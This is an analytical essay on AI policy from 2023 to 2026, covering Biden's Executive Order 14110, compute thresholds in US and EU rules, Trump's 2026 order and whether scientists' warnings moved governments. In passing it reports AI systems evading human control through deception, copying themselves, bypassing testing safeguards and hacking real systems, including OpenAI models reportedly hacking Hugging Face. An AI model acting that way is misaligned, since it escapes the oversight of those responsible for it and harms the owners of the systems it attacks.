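Seven companies made promises to the White House on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives joined Biden for the announcement (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Among other things, the companies said they would test their models before release, guard their weights against theft and develop ways to mark content made by AI.

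The commitments came quickly because they required only the companies' consent. Diamond had reported in June that officials were working them out with the companies and expected to announce them the next month. Meta took part although none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement, so a company could agree to test its products without accepting the scientists' worst fears.

Breaking the promises carried no specific penalty. Zients, an aide to Biden, told Axios (2023) that the administration would need legislation to hold companies accountable and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Reed, another aide, said that the government would have to do a lot more. Congress did not pass such a law, so the administration turned to a power the president already had.

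### Executive Order 14110

The order is about 20,000 words long and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. A president can direct federal officials without new legislation, but he needs a legal basis to impose duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over domestic industry. Both he and Donald Trump had invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fortune (2023) reported that the government could sue a company that did not comply.

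The order's most important requirement applied to developers of the most powerful models, which it identified partly by training compute. They had to tell the government when they were developing a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and share the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But Klare (2023) points out in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* that the government could not stop a company from selling a model that did badly in the tests. Klare thought the tests might still influence companies, since large customers such as the Defense Department could refuse to buy a flawed product.

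Biden's order was a binding rule, the strongest of the four grades of response, and he issued it without a vote in Congress. It was also narrow. Bengio had asked senators for licences and limits on unacceptable risks, and the pause letter had asked for a halt, but the order required companies only to report what they were doing and did not restrict it.

Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was to write voluntary standards for red-team testing. During the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and run them with companies that agreed. Like its British counterpart, the institute could not compel a company to hand over a model.

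Officials had between 90 days and a year to carry out most of the instructions, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. Prabhakar later said they had met all the 90-day deadlines. Within days of the order, the White House budget office published draft guidance on the government's own use of AI. Levy suggested to Prabhakar that companies might adopt such standards for all their customers because the government was such a large one, and she agreed this could help.

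### Whose dangers the order addressed

Like the scientists, labour and civil rights groups tried to influence the order. These groups, important allies of Biden's party, pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) met officials to argue that algorithms should "work for all of us and not just a few". Boak and O'Brien describe this pressure as significant. The order gave nearly everyone some of what they wanted, but some got more than others.

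| Danger | Who had pressed it | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Amodei, among others | Required test results from developers and set up screening of synthetic biological material |
| Loss of control | Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Covered it in the reporting duty, with no power to stop or recall a model |
| Fake images and voices | Many critics; also Biden's own experience | Ordered guidance on labels and watermarks |
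| Discrimination | Civil rights groups | Directed agencies to protect civil rights, including in their own use of AI |
| Harm to workers | Labour groups | Included measures on workers' rights |

The order does mention loss of control. Its definition of the models that developers had to report gives three examples of the serious risks a model might pose: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first resembles the danger Amodei had described to senators in July, and the third is close to what Bengio and Russell feared.

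Biological screening went further than most of the order's safety measures. Life-science researchers who wanted federal money would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that followed the new standards. This requirement would make biological weapons harder to produce whether or not the instructions came from an AI. No comparable measure existed for loss of control, because nobody knew how to screen a model for a hidden tendency to escape.

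Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's earlier AI principles, said that the use of AI by police and border agencies remained one of the hardest problems inside the government. Errors in facial recognition, for example, have contributed to mistaken arrests. The civil rights groups therefore also got less than they wanted on these uses of AI, where the government itself was causing the harm.

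The list of risks that officials gave reporters on 3 May already included cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy, deepfakes and jobs. Prabhakar's account of the finished order a year later has nearly the same categories. Warnings after 3 May therefore cannot have put those subjects on the agenda. The October order also covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control, which were not on the May list, at least as the official described it to the press. If the scientists and the worried executives affected the order's contents, these two subjects are where they most likely did so.

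The scientists' warnings were not the only possible reason for the White House's concern about catastrophic risks. Jake Sullivan's national security staff were working on AI separately, and specialists in biological weapons already knew, without Hinton's warnings, that a helpful chatbot could be dangerous. Prabhakar said her colleagues had deliberately covered a broad range of risks because these would affect different people at different times. A government that tries to cover every risk will probably include extinction, even if the people who fear it have persuaded no one. In Britain, by contrast, Sunak's decision to make catastrophic risk the subject of his summit is better evidence that the scientists' warnings had affected him.

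### Revocation and the order of June 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The reporting duty that Biden had imposed through the order had lasted less than fifteen months. Because the duty rested on an executive order, Trump could end it without Congress, which Zients had hoped to prevent by asking for legislation.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, but both governments seem to have kept working on the dangers.

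Anthropic's Mythos model brought advanced AI back before the president in 2026. It had drawn attention in Washington because it could find security flaws in widely used software, and in April the White House chief of staff was due to meet Amodei about it (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Officials drafted an executive order, but in May Trump withdrew it at the last minute, saying he disliked parts of it and that it might weaken America in its competition with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June, and Quartz (2026) reports that Mythos helped shape it.

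Under Trump's new order, developers can submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review before releasing them, according to Simple News Channel's *Sam Altman visits Washington for White House and Hill meetings* (2026). The review is voluntary, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026) describes the approach as light-touch and popular with the industry. Biden had required companies to share their test results but, unlike Trump, had not asked them to wait for a government response before releasing a model. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to share results or wait for a review.

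Mythos affected policy much as the laptop demonstration in the Oval Office had three years earlier, by showing officials something AI could already do. Biden had watched a chatbot write a song, so he had to imagine the harm or take an expert's word for it. Mythos demonstrated a dangerous ability, and Trump's officials could look at the flaws it had found.

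## Where rule-writers needed measurements

Watching a computer imitate him could convince President Biden that AI was dangerous, but to write a reporting duty, his staff had to tell companies which models it covered. Neither Hinton's warnings nor the extinction statement helped with this, because neither distinguished between models.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide the regulator's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, what level of it should trigger regulation, and what companies whose models exceed that level must do. The extinction statement named a risk. The pause letter also pointed to some models, those "more powerful than GPT-4", but its drafters never proposed a numerical threshold. Regulators need one, and officials in Washington and Brussels chose an amount of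 training compute.

### The American line

Biden's order of October 2023 first described in words the models it covered. Among other things, they had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed well at dangerous tasks. A company could not easily apply this description to a model it had not yet trained. Biden told the commerce secretary to write a technical definition. Until it was ready, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023).

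Besides their plans and test results, developers above the threshold had to report how they protected their models from theft. Until the government published testing guidance, the results had to include any tests of whether a model could copy itself, a danger that Russell had raised in the Senate. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

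The order does not explain why it sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The best account is second-hand, from *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a briefing on the order. He told Time that, according to an administration official there, the threshold was meant to exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation.

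If Scharre's account is right, officials must have known roughly how much compute the best models used and how quickly it was growing. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* put the rumoured figure for GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold. With compute doubling every six months, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. The scaling laws had persuaded Ben Buchanan that compute mattered, and he told ChinaTalk that one of his later White House jobs was with the chief of staff's office. He therefore understood the trend and worked close to the people in charge of the order, though this does not show who picked the threshold.

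Trend data probably helped officials set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but they had no evidence that models became dangerous at that point. Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary. Officials guessed which models would come next and judged that the government should hear about them early.

### The European line

The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and crossing it has heavier consequences. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the line poses "systemic risk", so the company that develops it must meet the Act's extra duties for the most capable models. The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line or of learning that it will.

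The size threshold mainly determines whether the company or the Commission has to make the case. A company may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission may decide that a smaller model is dangerous, after considering such things as how many people use it, how independently it can act and what tools it can access.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, says the threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far. It adds that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, citing an estimate by Epoch AI. Legislators gave their own reasons in an explanatory passage at the front of the law, reproduced on the Commission's *Recital 111* page. They call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say the threshold should move as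 algorithms and hardware improve, apparently because they had learned from the compute studies that training compute changes over time. Neither explanation shows why they chose 10²⁵ rather than, say, three times as much.

Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially exceeded the EU's compute threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it too. Nobody had officially reported a model above the American threshold.

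Two of the researchers who measured compute later advised on the rules. Jaime Sevilla and Lennart Heim, who had charted the six-month doubling in a 2022 study, helped write a study for the European Commission on how to count training compute and when to revise the threshold. In its summary, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews and suggest that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run. The European Commission (2025) reports that the wider project, which produced six studies, informed its guidelines.

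Those guidelines use a second, lower figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Commission had first considered a figure of 10²².

### A worked example

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text its developers used can estimate its training compute:

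*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. This gives

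6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide, gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's test, but the EU's threshold for systemic risk was about 32 times GPT-3's compute, and the American threshold was about 317 times.

If the largest training runs start at *C* and double every *T* years, they reach a threshold *L* after

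*t* = *T* × log₂(*L*/*C*).

If compute doubles every six months, a 32-fold increase (about five doublings) takes about 2.5 years, and a 317-fold increase (about 8.3 doublings) takes about 4.2 years. Starting from GPT-3's release in May 2020, the largest runs should have crossed the European threshold in late 2022 and the American one in the summer of 2024. The first date fits GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after months of work. The second was perhaps a little early. In September 2024, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reported that companies had probably started to build models above 10²⁶ operations but that none was publicly available.

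The answer is proportional to the doubling time, so the disagreements among the compute studies matter a great deal here.

| Doubling time | Years from GPT-3 to the EU line | Years from GPT-3 to the US line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5.2 months (Epoch AI, 2026) | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 months (Sevilla and colleagues, all systems after 2010) | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 months (Sevilla and colleagues, largest models) | 4.2 | 6.9 |

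An official who trusted the top row would have expected models to cross the American threshold in 2022, while one who trusted the bottom row would have expected it in 2027. An error in the estimate of GPT-3's compute matters much less, because if the true figure were half as large, each date would be only one doubling time later. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals 3.3 doublings, so if compute doubled every six months, the American rules would start to cover models about 20 months later than the European ones.

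The same formula shows how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months since GPT-4's release, those runs would now use about 175 times as much as GPT-4 did, or roughly 350 times the EU's threshold. Legislators set that threshold to pick out the most advanced models, but it would now also cover many that are far behind them.

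In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission planned to brief the governments in September, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. As of 27 July 2026, the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵, although it allows the Commission to change the figure without a new act of Parliament (European Commission, *Article 51*).

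### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They recommend using it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, then basing the company's obligations on the results. EU law already treats social media this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks to society, whether or not anyone has shown that it does harm.

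Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It is easy to calculate, and a firm that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the company's secrets. A high threshold also exempts small companies, because they can't afford that much compute.

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for treating compute as a proxy for risk. In the same July 2024 paper, quoted by KSL, she called existing thresholds shortsighted. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that a threshold of 10²⁶ might stop somebody from building a model that could cure cancer. That objection does not apply to the American order, which required only a report, though California legislators were then considering stricter duties at the same threshold. Anthony Aguirre, whose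 Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted. He still thought the number was "sort of the best thing we have", and that its faults were a poor reason to do nothing.

Hooker's criticism has become stronger in one respect, because developers can now get more from a model without a larger training run. They can let it reason at length before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both methods use compute after training, which neither threshold includes. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations but needs only 10²⁴ with heavy use of such methods, which would put the model below both thresholds.

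Better algorithms have a similar effect more gradually. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, as British officials reported in 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations then could be matched three years later with an eighth as many. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, but one who fears a particular ability, such as designing a virus, should lower it as that ability comes to require less compute.

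Thresholds based on training compute can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to designate it anyway because of what it can do. Biden's separate threshold for models trained on biological data would easily have covered a model of that size.

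Companies may also keep a model just below a compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy researcher, raised this possibility with Time within days of Biden's order. Heim and Koessler answer that a model trained with less compute is generally weaker and less risky, so avoiding the threshold this way is self-defeating. That was a good answer in 2024, but it becomes less convincing the more ability developers can add after training.

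### The British paper on frontier AI

In October 2023 the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit that includes several charts. One shows the exponential growth in training compute for OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023. Others show prediction error falling and scores on broad tests rising as compute increases. Another shows particular abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, which officials used to explain why nobody could reliably predict what the next model would be able to do.

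The officials wrote that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. That implies a doubling every 4.7 months, faster than the six months Sevilla and colleagues had found, though such figures depend heavily on the systems and dates chosen as endpoints. The officials expected rapid progress for several years, but thought that sustaining the pace past 2030 would probably need new approaches, because a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of pounds. They also reported that many researchers did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within 20 years.

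Bengio, Hooker and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, commented on the paper before publication. A companion paper from GO-Science, the government's science office, drew on more than 50 experts and on research that began in April 2023, before the extinction statement.

Sunak announced the government's analysis in his Royal Society speech and called it "a stark warning". The dangers he listed match its contents, but he used none of its measurements. He was willing to use technical figures, since he told the same audience that a Google quantum computer could solve in 200 seconds a problem that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The analysis's charts may have influenced him or his advisers in private, but he made his public case with testimony.

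### Bengio's international report

Bengio chaired the expert report on AI science that Sunak had proposed in the same speech. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

In 2023 Bengio had asked senators to trust his judgment that human-level AI might be a few years away. As chair he had to assemble evidence that other specialists could check, including those who disagreed with him. The report features trend data prominently and makes no policy recommendations. In the 2025 edition the team projected that, if recent growth continued, developers would train some models in 2026 with about 100 times the compute of the largest models of 2023. That is about 4.6-fold growth a year, close to the pace Sevilla and colleagues had measured. In the 2026 edition the team used a measure closer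 to ability, reporting that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

Britain could have appointed Bengio for his scientific standing alone, not because of his warnings. But governments that wanted a neutral account evidently did not consider his public alarm disqualifying.

### From compute to ability

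Task length has become a common measure of AI progress since 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It calculates the model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years. An official can understand "an hour of an expert's work" without knowing what an operation or a prediction error is, and no longer has to infer ability from compute.

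At least one minister, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan, has since cited such a measure to legislators. In September 2026 he gave Parliament the five-month doubling time for cyber tasks. The figure concerned a dangerous skill, so his listeners could see why it mattered without a separate argument. It may have helped the case for the inspection powers that ministers proposed a month later, but the incidents Narayan reported alongside it were at least as good a reason to act.

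American officials have also moved from measuring compute towards testing ability. Trump's June 2026 order offers companies a voluntary review of their most advanced models. Whether a model qualifies depends on how it performs on tests of its cyber skills, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, and the order has no compute threshold. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies had 60 days to develop the tests and decide what result would qualify a model.

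Such tests measure something much closer to the danger than a count of operations does, but officials can run them only once a model exists. The tests are also classified, so an outsider who roughly knows a model's size cannot work out whether it crosses Trump's threshold, as they could with Biden's.

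## How much of the response the warnings caused

The claim that the scientists' warnings moved governments in 2023 has four premises:

1. Officials heard the warnings.
2. Their positions changed afterwards.
3. Without the warnings, the change would have been smaller or would have come later.
4. Trend data alone would not have produced it.

Politicians certainly noticed the warnings. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, and twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply to the pause letter. The case that the warnings changed policy is stronger for some governments than for others. Britain changed its policy most, from a white paper in March that proposed no new regulator to a summit and a testing institute in November. The EU and the United States had begun to change theirs before the scientists issued their warnings.

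The fourth premise is plausible, because researchers had been publishing charts of the growth in AI compute since 2018 and no government had built a safety policy on them by the end of 2022. But hardly any officials had used ChatGPT by then, so a fair test would need a 2023 in which Hinton and Bengio responded to ChatGPT with charts and signed no statements.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which is a claim about what would have happened if the scientists had kept quiet. That can't be tested directly, so the available evidence is the order of events, officials' own explanations, and how governments treated similar warnings in other years.

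### What came before the warnings

A warning cannot have caused something that happened before it.

| Warning | Already done or under way | Came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March | The Council's text on general-purpose AI; the rapporteurs' proposals for outside audits | The reply from members of the European Parliament |
| Hinton's departure, 1 May | Biden's ChatGPT demonstration; Britain's taskforce | The White House meeting, which officials had probably planned already |
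| Extinction statement, 30 May | The White House meeting; Sunak's meeting with the executives | Endorsements by Sunak and von der Leyen; Biden's order; the Bletchley summit |

The pause letter therefore could not have caused the EU's decision to regulate general-purpose models, and the extinction statement could not have caused the White House meeting or Britain's taskforce. Of the remaining responses, the warnings most plausibly caused the two leaders' endorsements, Sunak's decision to focus his summit on catastrophic risk, and the passages on biological weapons and loss of control in Biden's order.

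This test can also rule out a warning that did influence a government. Scientists talk to officials in private, so a government can act on a warning before the public has heard it, as Sunak may have done with the extinction statement.

The fact that a government acted after the warnings is much weaker evidence that the warnings caused it to act. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a state might serve its own interests by halting work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. To show that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, the paper says the expert warnings "triggered rapid political action". It cites measures that followed the warnings: Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the British and American AI safety institutes, and an agreement in May 2024 by eleven countries and the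 EU to form a network of such institutes.

The paper's only evidence that the warnings triggered the response is that the response came after them. The passage mentions neither ChatGPT nor Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, had been more careful in his 2024 review of the letter's first year. He listed the order, the summit and the AI Act as things that had happened since the letter, without saying that it had caused them.

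The new institutions would be weak evidence for the paper's conclusion even if the warnings had caused them. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let *C* be how bad a state thinks that catastrophe would be, as a multiple of how good a safe victory would be. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. Racing then gives a speed advantage of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and a state will match its rival's pause if

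*C* ≥ (1/0.15) × (1 − *e*⁻¹·⁵) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6.

If the rival keeps racing, the state will pause only if *C* is at least about 8.9. A government gives up far less by setting up a testing institute than by leaving the race, so it could sensibly set one up even when *C* was far below 1.6.

### What officials said had moved them

Officials gave several explanations for what they did in 2023. Sunak cited the scientists. Biden's aides talked about fake images, a cloned voice and a film. The members of the European Parliament mentioned the public's new access to powerful AI first and the pause letter second.

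A more recent case shows how hard such accounts are to use. In September 2026 several staff of AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and members of Congress from both parties began promoting AI bills. Solender wrote that these "doomsday warnings" had given existing proposals new life. But Hawley and Blumenthal, in a letter he quotes, instead credited AI agents' hacks of public websites and systems, which had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They had introduced their bill in 2025, so neither the hacks nor the new warnings can have led them to write it. They cited the hacks to explain why congressional leaders should hold a vote.

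Officials' explanations can give warnings too much credit or too little, because officials tend to give the reason that will best persuade their listeners. A senator frightened by a researcher's forecast might talk about a hack instead, because a hack is harder to dispute. No comparable incident involving AI had happened by 2023, and the best authority Sunak could cite was a list of famous scientists. He may have cited them because they had convinced him, or because they made a decision he had already taken look responsible.

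Officials may also not know what changed their minds. A president who remembers a striking demonstration may have taken it seriously only because his advisers had been briefing him for weeks. Statements made before a change of position are more reliable than later recollections, because nobody can shape them to fit the outcome. Dragoș Tudorache's remarks in February 2023 differ from his proposals in mid-March, which is good evidence that something changed his mind before the pause letter.

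### Similar warnings in other years

Eminent scientists had warned about AI before 2023 without prompting a similar response from governments, which suggests that warnings alone were not enough. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell among others, that called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. No government responded with a summit or a safety institute. In October 2016 a White House report on AI concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

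In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. The same week, an American official told the UN that the United States rejected international control of AI.

The Future of Life Institute followed on 22 October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, about twice as many as the pause letter has. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and seven former members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former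 adviser to Trump, among them. The idea reached legislators slowly. Eleven months after the statement, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British government refused a similar request from members of Parliament that month.

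By then a new warning had caught the public's attention. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over what he considered irresponsible development of AI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also gave warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

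Thirteen days after Coxon resigned, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Initially, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). This was faster than in 2023, when von der Leyen took 15 weeks to quote the extinction statement, but 20 governments seldom agree on a text within two weeks, so the work had probably begun before Coxon resigned. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked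 Hugging Face in July.

In Washington, the warnings mostly drew attention. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators behind one bill. But less than two days after Coxon's first post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week, so they had almost certainly started work on it before he posted. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and the committee would not act before the November election. Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". At the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recorded.

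Hinton and Bengio continued their warnings on 28 September, when they joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in saying that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported their appeal to governments. In October, they and about 400 other scientists asked for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulation*).

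| Warning | What people had seen AI do | What the signatories wanted | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Little that they could try for themselves | Research | Almost none |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | ChatGPT, six months old | A higher priority for the risk | Endorsements, followed by a summit and institutes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Chatbots, by then familiar | A ban | A few legislators took up the idea |
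| Warnings of September 2026 | AI agents hacking real systems | Faster and stronger government action | Many leaders called for control; American bills stalled |

Three differences between 2023 and 2025 seem to explain the earlier warnings' success better than the signatories do, since Hinton and Bengio signed in both years. ChatGPT was new in 2023, so officials were still working out what it meant. The extinction statement asked for so little that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it, whereas the ban proposed in 2025 would have stopped their work. And Biden and Sunak wanted to be seen acting on AI safety, while Trump did not.

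Four cases cannot show which factor mattered most, because several changed at once. Trump's opposition, for example, could explain the weak American response in 2025 and 2026 even if the warnings were as persuasive as ever. A government that had already set up an institute in 2023 also had less left to do in 2025.

### The case for ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the governments' response. It came before every warning and nearly every government action, and officials could judge it without trusting a scientist. Their voters, children and staff were using ChatGPT, so officials would have heard about AI even if they had never used it themselves.

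ChatGPT also explains why the response was so broad. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, according to figures in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440 per cent, and enacted 14. Many of the new state laws covered police use of AI, automated profiling or deepfakes in political advertisements, none of which was the subject of the extinction statement. China announced plans for an AI law in the same year.

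ChatGPT also helped cause the warnings. Bengio told senators that it had surprised him and shortened his forecast. If ChatGPT alarmed both scientists and officials, and the scientists were quicker to speak, their warnings would come before government action even if no official listened.

ChatGPT explains less well what officials said. Someone who tried it in January 2023 might have worried about homework, fraud or jobs, but would have had no obvious reason to worry about human extinction. ChatGPT can explain why Sunak wanted a policy on AI, but not why he talked about losing control of the technology.

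### A survey before and after

Hatz and colleagues put the same survey questions to 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and to another 504 in May and June 2023.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
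| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

With samples of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 18-point rise in support for regulation. A rough 95 per cent range for the true rise is 12 to 24 points. Republicans appear to have changed more than Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

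More surprisingly, the officials' views on particular dangers and policies hardly moved. The main analysis found no significant change in what they expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or democracy between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for specific measures such as bias audits. They wanted more regulation without having become clearly more attached to any one rule. (When the researchers treated "don't know" answers as missing instead of neutral, officials did expect fewer benefits in 2023.)

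The survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the scientists' warnings because both came between the two rounds. By May 2023 the officials had had six months to try ChatGPT, and the pause letter and Hinton's departure had made news. The extinction statement came out while the second round was under way. The researchers did not ask whether respondents had used ChatGPT or heard of Hinton, and they surveyed different people each time, so they could not tell whether any individual had changed their mind. They acknowledge that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences", though they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

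A third round in February 2023 would have helped a great deal, because it would have reached officials after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter. If the records include the date of each reply, someone could still compare officials who answered just before 30 May with those who answered just after. That would test only the effect of the extinction statement, and people who reply late may differ from those who reply early.

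Local officials are also a poor stand-in for heads of government. Most respondents thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt they knew too little to make them.

### Whether argument alone changes minds

In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with the extinction statement's main claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nobody seems to have polled the same wording before ChatGPT, so the result does not show how much ChatGPT or the scientists had changed people's minds. It does suggest that an American politician could endorse the statement without much risk of annoying voters. But in an earlier 2023 poll, cited by Roussel and colleagues, only 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

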